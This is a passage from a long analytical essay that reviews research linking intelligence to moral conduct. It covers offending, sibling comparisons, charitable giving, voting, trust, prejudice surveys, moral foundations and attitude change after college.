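where A is ability, P(A) is the share of people at that ability who offend, and π(A) is the chance that an offender ends up with a charge. The register contains only D(A), the product. If clever offenders are harder to catch, π falls as A rises, and D falls faster than P does. For detection to explain the whole pattern, though, it would have to differ a great deal. In serious theft, the risk of a first charge was about nine times as high in the riskiest ability group as in the least risky, even after adjustment for family background. The police would have to catch thieves from the first group nine times as often.

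Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether delinquency is linked to low IQ because less intelligent delinquents are more likely to be caught. Among 13-year-olds in Dunedin, New Zealand, they compared delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record, and children with no history of delinquency. If detection explained the link, the delinquents with no police record should have scored about as well as the non-delinquent children. Instead, the two delinquent groups had similar IQs, and both scored significantly lower than the non-delinquent children.

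The result may not hold for adults, because a 13-year-old's offences seldom require much planning or a convincing account in a police interview. Some evidence suggests that ability matters more later. In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) used an American survey that follows people from adolescence into adulthood and found that those with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. Frisell and colleagues also think it likely that violent offenders of low ability are easier to identify, less deceptive and worse at handling interrogation and court, and that this explains part of their own result.

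Differences in detection cannot explain the whole link between IQ and offending, because the link also appears when researchers ask people what they have done. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber, 1993) studied 13-year-old boys in Pittsburgh. According to Wright, the boys' IQs correlated −0.22 with the delinquency they reported. The relation remained after adjustment for race, class and how hard the boys had tried on the test. Across the older literature, Wright finds that IQ correlates somewhat more strongly with official records than with self-reports, so detection seems to exaggerate a real difference in behaviour.

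### Brothers, fathers and genes

Galloway and Pudney tested whether family background explains the link by adjusting for an unusually full family history, including parents' education, each parent's years in work, and the child's age if the parents divorced. The ability gap shrank only a little. The ability group with the highest risk still had 4.65 times the risk of the lowest-risk group for alcohol offences, 7.74 times for violence and 9.33 times for serious theft.

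Registers don't cover everything that happens in a family, however, so adjusting for what they do record can miss a lot. When Frisell and colleagues held constant family income, having a single mother and the size of the home town, their coefficient changed only from −0.19 to −0.18. When they compared full brothers, who share far more than those three things, it fell to −0.10. They had 119,195 pairs of full brothers raised together, and half-brothers for comparison. Two earlier studies of siblings, one of 105 delinquents and the other of 411 twins, had found no significant link within families, but they were far too small to establish whether there was one.

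| Pairs | Ordinary coefficient | Coefficient within pairs | Expected within pairs from test error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

The last column is there because errors in the test matter more when brothers are compared. Suppose that 90% of the variance in scores reflects real ability and 10% is random error. Full brothers' scores correlate 0.49, so about half of the variance is common to the pair and drops out of the comparison. This shared variance all reflects real ability, since brothers do not share random errors. Real ability therefore accounts for (0.90 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 80%, of the remaining variance. The larger share of error brings the coefficient closer to zero, so we would expect −0.19 × 0.80/0.90,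 or −0.17, even if family background played no part. If the test is only 80% reliable, the expected figure is −0.14.

The observed coefficient of −0.10 is smaller than either, so brothers must share something else that affects both their scores and their risk of violence. The drop is larger for brothers who grew up in the same home, which suggests that upbringing plays a part, and Frisell and colleagues speculate about parenting and neglect. But about 60% to 70% of the expected coefficient remains. For two brothers with IQs of 85 and 115, the observed coefficient implies risks of roughly 8% and 4%, compared with 11% and 2.5% for unrelated men.

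The remaining association should not all be attributed to intelligence. Brothers still differ genetically, and comparing them cannot separate ability from any trait on which they resemble each other about as much as they do in ability. Frisell and colleagues give impulsivity as an example. An impulsive boy of average intelligence might rush through the test and also start fights.

Genes seem to be part of the explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* describes research led by Antti Latvala on more than a million Swedish men. Sons of fathers with criminal records tended to have lower test scores, and the researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share rather than to any direct effect of the father's behaviour. So some of the genetic differences that raise the risk of crime are also associated with lower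 scores. The correlation between fathers and sons doesn't show whether these differences lower ability, which then leads to crime, or affect ability and temperament separately.

In *Genetics and Crime*, Wertz, Caspi and Belsky (2018) used a polygenic score that adds up the tiny effects of a very large number of genetic variants associated with how long people stay in education. In 1,999 British twins and 918 people from the Dunedin study, a lower score predicted a criminal record, but only modestly, as expected from a score that accounted for less than 5% of the differences in educational attainment itself. Children with lower scores already had lower cognitive ability in primary school, but they also had less self-control, more trouble with schoolwork and more truancy. The score is therefore not a genetic measure of intelligence alone, and any of these differences could help explain its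 link with crime.

### School and lawful prospects

Wright says that failure at school is probably the most widely accepted explanation of how low scores lead to crime, and that it has strong support. Much of the support comes from studies in which the link between IQ and delinquency shrinks once researchers adjust for school performance. Frisell and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because whatever makes a child behave badly can also lower the child's marks. They add that low IQ and conduct disorder are already associated before children start school.

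A small Swedish study by Håkan Stattin and Ingrid Klackenberg-Larsson, which Wright describes, supports the same point over a longer period. It followed 122 boys to the age of thirty, and their IQs at three correlated at −0.25 with their registered offences. School failure could hardly have produced an IQ difference that was already there at three, though it may keep a boy on a course towards crime.

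The same finding counts against the idea that crime lowers IQ. This could have happened in the Nordic studies, because conscripts took the tests at about 18 to 20, when many had already offended, and drug use, head injuries and missed schooling might have lowered their scores. There is more direct evidence on schooling. In *Effect of secondary education on cognitive and non-cognitive skills*, Kuhakoski, Pekkarinen and colleagues compared applicants just above and just below the admission cutoffs for Finland's general secondary schools, who are nearly alike. Admission made no difference to later scores on the Finnish army's tests. Missing out on such a school therefore probably doesn't explain a young offender's low score.

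Galloway and Pudney offer an explanation that needs no difference in values or foresight at all. They model a teenager who weighs the proceeds of a crime against its costs. In the simplest version the teenager cares only about expected income and plans to be an honest adult, and crime is worthwhile if

b > pF + β(L + pC).

Here b is what the crime brings in, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the fine. L is the adult income lost by spending time on crime instead of school, and C is the further income lost because of a criminal record. As before, β is the weight a person gives to the future.

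More able people generally get more out of an education and a clean record, so their L and C are larger. This can lead two boys to act differently even if neither cares about the victim. If b = 10, p = 0.2, F = 10 and β = 0.5, the right-hand side for a boy with L = 10 and C = 20 is 2 + 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 9. This is less than b, so he gains by committing the crime. For a boy with twice as much to lose (L = 20 and C = 40), it is 2 + 0.5 × (20 + 8) = 16, which is more than b, so he doesn't commit the crime.

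The model also implies that being better at evading the police makes crime more attractive. If the abler boy's chance of getting caught is 0.1 instead of 0.2, his costs fall from 16 to 13. On that account alone, more intelligent people should offend more. They offend less, so other differences must outweigh this one. Their better prospects could be enough. Patience would also help, since more intelligent people discount the future somewhat less, and a higher β raises the cost of crime just as higher earnings do.

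This explanation is persuasive for theft but less so for violence. Galloway and Pudney accept that their analysis is incomplete for crimes not committed for gain. A fight outside a bar brings in no money, and few of the people in it are thinking about their future earnings, yet the gap for violence is among the widest in the Norwegian data. Poor self-control seems to explain violence better.

### Very high IQs and white-collar crime

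Registers contain too few extremely intelligent people to study, so the criminologist James Oleson sought them out. *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) describes his survey of 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7, whom he asked about 72 offences. About one person in 1,700 scores that high, so the Finnish sample would have included only about a dozen. A control group of 756 people had an average IQ of 115.4.

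Oleson and Chappell (2012) compared self-reports of eight violent crimes from a high-IQ group and a control group. A larger share of the high-IQ group reported committing these crimes, and the group also reported more frequent offending and more arrests, but fewer convictions. If these reports are accurate, a study based on convictions would have wrongly found less offending in the high-IQ group.

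There are good reasons to doubt that the higher rates apply to very intelligent people in general. According to the news site Quartz, most of the sample belonged to a society for people with exceptional IQs, and the rest came from elite colleges and, in a few cases, from prison. Anyone recruited in prison has a criminal history, and people who join a high-IQ society may be unusual in other ways. The controls were also unusual, with IQs a standard deviation above the average. The eight "violent crimes" include attempting suicide and carrying a concealed weapon, so a higher total does not necessarily mean more harm to other people.

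Hirschi, who had helped to revive the subject in 1977, took the finding more seriously. In a comment on Oleson's book, he accepted that intelligence protects less against offending at the extreme top, and attributed this to the distance between such people and everyone else rather than to their intelligence. The upturn in the Finnish curve fits that, but it is small and concerns a much less exceptional group. The safest conclusion seems to be that the steady decline in offending through the ordinary range of ability cannot be extended to IQs of 150.

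White-collar crime is a larger gap in the evidence. Embezzling from a company or falsifying its accounts usually requires a position of trust there, and intelligent people are more likely to reach one. Wright raises the possibility that high IQ increases this kind of offending by providing the opportunity. The Nordic register studies do not test this. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few to analyse. The Finnish records end at age 21, before most men have managed other people's money. The Swedish follow-up is long enough but covers only violent crime.

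The overall negative link between IQ and arrest can hide differences even among more ordinary crimes. Altikriti (2022), in *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest Using a Differential Offenses Hypothesis*, separated aggressive offences from property offences in two American samples and found a more complex pattern. The link is best established for the crimes that young men commit and the police pursue. It is an open question whether intelligent adults are more honest when they handle other people's money, and Pogge's doubts about using prisons as a guide to morality apply most strongly to such conduct.

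### Inferring values from a clean record

Intelligence might improve people's values by helping children learn them. Parents teach right and wrong largely by talking, and Wright finds general support for the theory that children with weak verbal skills have more trouble learning this way. That would explain why, among the Pittsburgh boys, delinquency correlated −0.33 with verbal IQ but only −0.06 with scores on non-verbal tasks such as visual puzzles. But Schwartz and colleagues looked for a special role for verbal ability in their far larger sample and found none. Deficits in spatial reasoning, which has little to do with moral instruction, were linked to crime about as strongly as verbal deficits were.

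Researchers found that most offenders seem to recognise the norms they break, which is partly why the theory of the feebleminded criminal failed. Many offenders may instead lack self-control, and a man who hits someone in a rage and is ashamed the next day can have much the same values as a man who keeps his temper. Criminal records are therefore weaker evidence of a person's values than they look, especially since someone with a clean record may still have committed cruelties that were legal or that a government ordered.

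If more intelligent people offended less because they cared more about others, we would expect the widest gaps for crimes that hurt someone. The Norwegian figures partly fit this, with wider gaps for violence and serious theft than for alcohol offences. But petty theft also has a victim, and its gap, at 4.70, is almost the same as the gap for alcohol offences and half as large as the gap for serious theft. Serious theft does more damage than petty theft and carries a heavier punishment, so both a kind person and a prudent one would avoid it more carefully. To separate concern for others from prudence, researchers would need data on offences that do grave harm at little risk to the offender, and those are least likely to appear in a police register.

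## Voting, charitable giving and trust in strangers

In Sweden, the tax agency records gifts to charity, the electoral rolls show who voted, and the vehicle register shows who owns a car that runs on electricity or ethanol. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) used these records to measure prosocial behaviour (conduct that benefits others at some sacrifice to oneself) and matched them to the intelligence tests that about 1.2 million people had taken for military service. Earlier work on the subject had mostly relied on questionnaires and small laboratory games.

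### Swedish givers and voters

Almost everyone in the study was a man born between 1951 and 1979. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the researchers looked at their conduct decades later. A man counted as a giver if a charity reported at least one gift from him of 200 kronor (about $20) or more between 2012 and 2015. The voting records came from the 2009 election to the European Parliament, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. A man counted as owning an eco-friendly car if anyone in his household owned one at some point from 2007 to 2015.

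According to Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, men who scored one standard deviation higher, or 15 IQ points, were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car. These percentages are relative, and few men gave or had such cars at all. An earlier draft by Elinder and Erixson, with estimates within about a percentage point of these, also gives the absolute differences. To turn those into correlations, divide the rise in the share of men who gave (β) by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a share p of all men gave:

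r = β/√(p(1 − p)) = 0.071/√(0.173 × 0.827) = 0.19.

| | Share of all men | Rise per 15 IQ points | Implied r | Rise per 15 IQ points within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 7.1 points | 0.19 | 4.7 points |
| Voted | 43% | 12.8 points | 0.26 | 4.8 points |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 points | 0.05 | about 1.6 points |

The links with giving and voting are therefore about as strong as the link between low scores and crime. On a straight-line estimate, about 24% of men with an IQ of 115 had a charitable gift recorded in the register, compared with 10% of men with an IQ of 85. Giving and voting both rose all the way up the nine-point scale, whereas the decline in offending in Finland levelled off near the top. Men in the top grade were more than twice as likely to give as men in the middle grade. About 3,000 women who had volunteered for the tests showed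 the same pattern for giving and voting, but not clearly for cars.

The tax register has a problem similar to the detection problem in police records. It includes a gift only if the donor gave the charity a personal identity number, which was needed for a tax reduction, and abler donors might have been more careful to do so. It therefore omits anonymous gifts such as coins in a collecting tin. Elinder and Erixson point out that the procedure was simple and that donations did not cluster at 2,000 kronor a year, the threshold for the tax reduction. This suggests that few people gave for the sake of the reduction, but it is weaker evidence that donors of all abilities were equally likely to provide their numbers.

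Voting raises a different doubt, because people who turn out may still vote for whatever suits them, even though a purely selfish person has little reason to spend an hour on a vote that will almost never decide an election. Elinder and Erixson do not describe any of the three behaviours as mainly prosocial. The choice of car is the weakest evidence of prosocial motives, since the buyer may have been thinking of fuel costs, and the man's wife may have chosen it.

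The researchers also compared twin brothers, who share a home, a school and usually a circle of friends. The published analysis included 5,786 male pairs, according to Petrova. In the draft, the link between ability and giving shrank by about two-fifths within pairs, and the link between ability and voting shrank by more than three-fifths. The estimate for cars changed little, but it was no longer statistically significant in the published version. Families therefore seem to explain most of the link with voting but less than half of the link with giving.

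In *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, a report to the project's funder, Elinder concludes that the links are probably causal. The twin comparison is good evidence for this, but not conclusive, because the researchers identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth. The sample therefore includes fraternal twins, who can differ genetically in temperament as well as ability. The researchers did control for a psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Within pairs, this rating was unrelated to giving or voting once ability was held constant, so a generally steadier character probably does not explain the result. They could not control for empathy, because the registers contain no measure of it.

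### Money, schooling and effort

Even if intelligence leads people to give more, they may not care more than others do. Giving may just be easier for them. The obvious reason would be higher income, but the links hardly changed when Elinder and Erixson held income constant.

Research on social class gives a rough check on that result. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) pooled 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that people of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. Its supplemental material reports a correlation of 0.086 between income alone and prosocial behaviour in daily life. If IQ and income correlated as strongly as 0.5, abler people's higher incomes would by themselves produce a correlation of only about 0.04 (0.5 × 0.086) between IQ and such behaviour, less than a quarter of the Swedish figure for giving. The exact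 number is unreliable because the pooled studies cover many countries and many kinds of helping, but it agrees with the twin data. Income over a few years also imperfectly measures how easily someone can spare the money, because it leaves out savings and job security.

Education seems to matter more. In Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), Erixson describes its role as important but maintains that intelligence has its own influence. Another Swedish study makes it less likely that education works by teaching people to be good citizens. In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling and gave it a stronger civic purpose, district by district. Elinder reports that pupils of the new schools did not grow up to be more generous, more tolerant, or more likely to vote or give blood. University might still have these effects.

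Spare time is harder to rule out, since the registers do not measure it. High earners may have more control over their hours, but they also lose more pay for each hour off work. Mental effort is probably a better explanation than spare time. Finding out about a European election, choosing a party and remembering the day are easier for some people than for others. A third Swedish study, of vaccination against Covid-19, shows how much such small obstacles can matter. Vaccination protects other people as well as oneself, and men with higher scores were more likely to get vaccinated and did so sooner, even when the researchers compared twins. But the gap almost vanished where the authorities sent people an appointment instead of leaving them to book one. The appointment should not have made so much difference if the men with lower scores had cared less about infecting others or had distrusted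 the vaccine more.

It would be useful to know how much of the gap in giving would close in the same way, since a standing donation also takes some arranging.

All three Swedish measures also concern help at a distance, where class differences are largest. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) took 245 of the studies that Wu and colleagues had collected and sorted them by whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. Class correlated 0.12 with help that cost money and involved no contact, such as donations. When helper and recipient met, the correlation was 0.02, whether or not the help cost money. Stark and colleagues argue that working-class people depend on each other more and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, which offsets their lack of money.

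Something similar may hold for ability. *Learning to give* (2026) used the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which follows American high school graduates and their siblings. People with more of the genetic variants associated with longer education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and volunteer, although the variants explained only about 2% of the differences between people. The variants had no clear link with informal helping, such as doing favours for neighbours. They are not a measure of intelligence, as the crime studies showed, so the result is only suggestive. Still, studies of intelligence and kindness might reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure favours to neighbours or donations recorded in the tax register.

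### Giving as a signal

Generosity can also pay. According to the theory of costly signalling, an expensive act can be reliable evidence of some hidden quality if people without that quality cannot afford it. Suppose that it is worth B to be taken for an able person, because others then want you as a friend, partner or ally. A gift costs an able donor less in the long run, since that donor can earn the money back more easily. Call the cost c₁ for an able donor and c₂ for a less able one. If

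c₁ < B < c₂,

only able people gain by giving, and observers are right to treat a gift as a sign of ability. With B = 100, c₁ = 60 and c₂ = 120, an able donor comes out 40 ahead and a less able donor would lose 20.

The psychologists Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte applied this idea to intelligence in 2007. They reasoned that intelligence predicts future resources, so a clever student can afford to be generous before having any money. In their experiment, the most generous contributors to a public goods game did better on Raven's matrices than the other players. Dean (2021), in *2 Personality Traits That Indicate High IQ*, quotes their conclusion that the evidence "supports the possibility" that unconditional altruism signals general intelligence.

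The theory is about why generosity evolved, so it does not imply that donors are insincere. A person may feel real sympathy even if sympathy spread among our ancestors because it impressed people. But if people now give to impress others, the gap in giving between more and less able people should shrink when nobody is watching.

Social class seems to be more strongly related to prosocial behaviour when other people can see it. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), an article from their institute, suggests that higher-class people may care a little more about their reputations, but adds that only a few studies made the comparison. Assuming the same of intelligence would be risky. A Swedish donor's gift is known to the charity and the tax agency, and to others only if the donor mentions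 it, so giving is a poor way to gain a reputation for generosity. The anonymous laboratory games are a better test, but they gave conflicting results on whether more intelligent people are more generous.

### Empathy and self-report

Intelligent people may also help more because they understand others better and so feel for them more. *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 518 Chinese undergraduates who completed Raven's matrices and questionnaires about how often they helped others, how empathetic they were and how important being moral was to their sense of self. Students with higher Raven's scores reported more helping. They also reported more perspective-taking, more concern for people in trouble and a stronger moral identity, and these differences statistically accounted for at least part of the link between scores and helping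 (Tyshko, 2020, *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*).

Perspective-taking is a skill that swindlers also need. Concern for people in trouble is much closer to a final goal, so this finding would be important evidence if it were reliable. But all the measures except the Raven score were students' self-reports. A student who likes to look good will claim both to feel for others and to help them, which makes empathy appear to explain helping even if it does not. All the answers also describe the same period, so they cannot show whether empathy led to helping or whether students who often help come to think of themselves as empathetic.

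The class studies show that self-descriptions can mislead. According to their *Supplemental Material*, class correlated 0.104 with prosocial behaviour when participants or people who knew them reported the behaviour, and 0.016 when researchers observed it. The second correlation could be due to chance. Elinder and Erixson's draft also relies on self-description for its closest measure of values. They asked 581 of the Swedish men to rate their altruism from 0 to 10, and men who scored a standard deviation higher on the intelligence test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher. That agrees with their giving, but it may partly reflect that higher scorers have a better idea of what a generous person is supposed to say.

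### Trusting and being trustworthy

More intelligent people are also more likely to say they trust strangers. Surveys usually ask whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful", and researchers call the first answer generalized trust. In *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States*, Carl and Billari (2014) compared the answers with scores on a ten-word vocabulary test in a large national survey. Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a 6 percentage point higher chance of trusting others, or 3.6 points after adjusting for education, income, race and other characteristics. With those adjustments, people with perfect scores were 34 points more likely to trust others than people who got every word wrong.

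The same link appears in Europe. Sturgis, Read and Allum (2010), in *Does intelligence foster generalized trust?*, found that British children who did better on tests at 10 or 11 were more trusting in early middle age. Their trust as adults cannot have raised their childhood scores. Carl and Billari also describe a Dutch study by Hooghe, Marien and de Vroome (2012), in which cognitive ability accounted for much of educated people's greater trust.

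Trust is a belief about how other people will behave. It benefits society, but a person can trust strangers and still cheat them. In the laboratory trust games, reflective people were more trusting but not significantly more trustworthy.

Sturgis and colleagues think that intelligent people trust others more because they are better at telling who deserves it. Good judgement should also help people spot the untrustworthy, but it could raise trust through experience. Suppose that 60% of people are reliable. If someone classifies people correctly 80% of the time and deals only with those who seem reliable, 86% of those people will be reliable, compared with 65% for someone who is right only 55% of the time. The better judge is betrayed less often, and may conclude that people in general are decent.

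None of these surveys measured how accurately people judged others, so they cannot test the explanation directly. Anonymous trust games provide a partial test, because players have no face or reputation to judge. More intelligent players were still more trusting, so skill at judging individuals cannot be the immediate cause. But they may have formed a more hopeful view of strangers outside the laboratory. Carl and Billari mention another possibility, that intelligent people mix with better-off people who have less reason to cheat. They consider this implausible because the link between intelligence and trust remained after many adjustments for social position, but such adjustments can miss a lot, as they did in the Swedish crime data.

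Evidence from 24,140 British adults suggests that the relation between intelligence and trust depends on people's surroundings. Chris Dawson's *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) found that the relation was weaker among people who had grown up with disadvantages such as workless parents or time in care. Neuroscience News' *Childhood Adversity Blunts the Social Benefits of Intelligence* (2026) reports that it was about half its usual strength in this group, and that it is also much weaker in poorer countries. Dawson suggests that lasting anxiety may be part of the reason. But the pattern would also appear if intelligent people learn faster how those around them behave and become trusting mainly where trust benefits them, which even a thoroughly selfish person could do.

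## Survey answers on prejudice and moral values

A donation or a clean criminal record is only indirect evidence of what a person cares about, so psychologists often ask people directly. Surveys can cover attitudes that official records don't, such as whether someone would mind a neighbour of another race. But people may not answer truthfully, and researchers have to decide which answers count as moral.

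### Childhood ability and adult prejudice

Psychologists usually define prejudice as a negative view of a group other than one's own. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) analysed data on 15,874 British people born in one week of 1958 or one week of 1970. The participants took intelligence tests at age 10 or 11, and in their early thirties they said how much they agreed with five statements such as "I wouldn't mind working with people from other races".

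| | Correlation between childhood ability and adult racism | Coefficient after adjusting for class and education | Share of the adjusted link that conservative views account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men born in 1958 | −0.19 | −0.11 | 92% |
| Women born in 1958 | −0.17 | −0.07 | 100% |
| Men born in 1970 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 92% |
| Women born in 1970 | −0.29 | −0.25 | 41% |

Hodson and Busseri measured conservatism with statements such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority". They argue that people of lower ability favour such views because they offer stability and order, and that the views then encourage prejudice. But the participants answered the questions about conservatism and race at the same age, so the data in the last column cannot show which attitude came first, or whether something else, such as upbringing, shaped both.

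Hodson and Busseri also make the link sound stronger than it is. They write that 62% of boys and 65% of girls in the 1970 group with below-median intelligence grew up to express above-median racism. These percentages come from a convention that adds half the correlation to 50%, not from counting people. If the scores were jointly normal, as in the earlier calculation, the shares would be 58% and 59%. An "above-median" answer also need not be a very racist one, because the median splits any population in half.

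Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015), in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*, pooled 23 samples with 27,011 people and found a correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice. Correcting for possible publication bias changed it only slightly, to −0.17. The correlation was stronger for ethnocentrism, a general dislike of other ethnic groups (−0.28), than for prejudice against particular groups (−0.16). The overall relation is about as strong as the links between ability and crime or charitable giving.

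More intelligent people might report less prejudice because they are better at hiding it. Onraet and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole link, because it takes no special ability to see which answer to a plain question about race is respectable. They add that the link also appears in young children, who tend to speak more freely. The evidence from children is weak, though. The link was strong only in samples of 20 to 53 children, and an unpublished sample of 395 had a correlation of 0.06 in the opposite direction.

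### Which groups people dislike

Most of this research measures prejudice against ethnic minorities, gay people and other groups that conservatives tend to like less than liberals do. Mark Brandt and Jarrett Crawford (2016) studied a wider range of groups, using data from 5,914 people. Medical Xpress' *Cognitive ability varies, but prejudice is universal* (2016) reports that low cognitive ability did not consistently predict prejudice. People of lower ability were more negative about groups that seem liberal or unconventional, and about groups that people do not choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People of higher ability were more negative about groups that seem conservative and conventional, such as Christians and the military.

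The usual correlation therefore depends partly on which groups researchers ask about, and it doesn't show that intelligent people are more tolerant of outsiders in general. But some dislikes are worse than others. A person can dislike the military because of what it does, whereas disliking someone for their skin colour has no such excuse. Anyone who draws this distinction may still think that the more intelligent group has the better pattern of dislikes, though someone who is religious or in the military might disagree.

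Wodtke (2016), in *Are Smart People Less Racist?*, also questioned whether people who give tolerant answers support measures that require sacrifice. He used survey answers from more than 44,000 white Americans between 1972 and 2010, and measured ability with a vocabulary test. Higher scorers were less likely to call black people lazy or unintelligent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The surprising relationship between intelligence and racism*, 95% of them said that black and white children should attend the same schools, but only 22% supported busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix the races. On jobs, Newswire's *Are Smart People Less Racist?* reports that 71% of the higher scorers recognised that employers discriminated against black applicants, while 12% supported racial preferences such as affirmative action.

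Those percentages do not show whether intelligence makes a difference without a comparison to less able whites. The University of Michigan's *Smart enough to know better* describes an earlier version of the research, in which higher-ability whites were less likely than other whites to support busing and affirmative action, and no more likely to support laws against housing discrimination.

Newswire's article concludes that the more intelligent respondents are "more sophisticated racists", but people can oppose a policy for many reasons. Some parents want a school close to home, and some people think employers should ignore race. Still, white respondents give up nothing by endorsing integrated schools in principle, whereas busing might affect their own children. If more intelligent white respondents cared more about black people's welfare, one would expect them to show at least a little more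 support for some policy that could require a sacrifice from them.

### Weaker support for every moral foundation

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic intuitions. Its first questionnaire measured five, which PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) lists as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. Researchers call care and equality "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other four "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Liberals mostly stress the individualizing foundations, while conservatives endorse all six.

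This makes the questionnaire unusually balanced politically. Disapproval of disobedience or sexual impurity counts as a moral concern, just as disapproval of cruelty does. In the British racism study, by contrast, agreeing that children should obey authority counted as a possible source of prejudice.

The two British studies mentioned earlier, from Zakharin and Bates (2025), *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, tested four predictions. Ability might have no relation to the foundations, strengthen all of them, weaken all of them, or strengthen the individualizing ones while weakening the rest. In the first study, 463 people took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks after the moral questionnaire. In the second, a larger group did both in one session. The researchers had published their hypotheses for this second study in advance.

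More intelligent people showed weaker support for all six moral foundations. The coefficients for general intelligence were −0.24 and −0.25 for the binding foundations and −0.19 and −0.18 for the individualizing ones. The familiar view of intelligent people as liberals fits only the results for the binding foundations, because liberals are thought to care a great deal about harm and equality, which are individualizing concerns.

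Zakharin and Bates favour the morality suppression model, in which analytic thinking weakens the quick emotional reactions behind moral intuitions. If the model were right, intelligent people should also be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, because an emotional aversion to harming someone is thought to be the main obstacle. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) combined three studies of such dilemmas, with 675 participants, and found a correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and choosing the better overall outcome. This is some evidence against the model, although people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas also depend on much besides emotion.

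### Benevolence among Australian job applicants

A much larger study seems to show the opposite for care. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, analysed 15,552 Australians' answers to a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The questionnaire covers ten values, including less obviously moral ones such as achievement, power and pleasure. People with higher general intelligence put more weight on benevolence (helping others), universalism (understanding and tolerance) and self-direction, and less on security, tradition and conformity.

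Both studies found that more intelligent people care less about tradition and authority. Their findings on concern for others, which matters more here, seem to conflict.

Part of it may come from the scoring. Some people give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire, so researchers who use Schwartz's values usually subtract each person's average rating before making comparisons. The result describes a person's priorities and no longer says how strongly that person holds values overall. The British coefficients can be treated in the same way. Suppose that someone one standard deviation higher in ability rates each of the four binding foundations 0.24 standard deviations lower, and care and equality 0.19 lower. That person's average falls by

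(4 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.19)/6 = 0.22.

Care and equality are 0.03 above this lower average, and the binding foundations are 0.02 below it. This changes the sign for care, which now matches the Australian result. More intelligent people could therefore rate care lower than others do and still rank it higher among their own values.

The differences in ranking are tiny, however. Most of the British result is a uniform drop across all six foundations. Such a drop need not mean that intelligent people hold their values less strongly, since they may endorse broad statements less firmly. Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and if people with low intelligence scores do this more often, they will seem to hold all six foundations more strongly. Researchers could check for this by adding statements unrelated to morality, or by reversing the wording of half the moral ones.

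A tendency to agree with survey statements cannot explain the British findings on racism. Hodson and Busseri counted agreement with their five statements as tolerance, so this tendency would have made people with low intelligence scores look less prejudiced.

One problem with the Australian figures is that participants filled in the questionnaire as part of a job application. Applicants have a reason to present themselves as helpful and independent, and the more intelligent ones may do it better. Hedrih (2024), *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes all the associations as weak. The link with benevolence came entirely from verbal ability. Abstract reasoning was related only to security and tradition, which people who scored lower on it valued more.

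The disagreement over equality may have a simpler explanation. Onraet and colleagues cite several studies in which more intelligent people were more conservative on economics but more liberal on social questions. Someone who is tolerant of minorities but comfortable with large differences in income would score high on universalism and low on equality. Whether that person is more or less moral depends on one's politics. The drop in care is harder to explain this way, since few people of any political view oppose caring for others.

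### Attitudes before and after college

Most of these studies measured attitudes only once, so they cannot show when clever people become more liberal. *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,769 young people in the Minnesota Twin Family Study from age 17. Participants answered a questionnaire on strict moral standards and respect for traditional authority, which covered obscenity, religion and parental discipline.

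At 17, intelligence was unrelated to how traditional people's answers were. Those who later went to a four-year university were, if anything, slightly more traditional. In *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, Petrova (2026) reports that by the ages of 24 and 29, people who never attended college had become a little more traditional, whatever their intelligence. People who attended college had become less traditional, and the most intelligent had changed most. This pattern was strongest among those who went on to graduate or professional school. In a separate sample of 3,291 parents, tested in middle age, the link between intelligence and untraditional views was also much stronger among those who had attended college.

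This differs from the idea that intelligent people are liberal because more of them go to college. That would be mediation, in which intelligence affects attitudes by way of education. Isen and colleagues found moderation, in which education changes the effect of intelligence. A simple model shows the difference:

traditionalism = a + b × IQ + c × C + d × (IQ × C).

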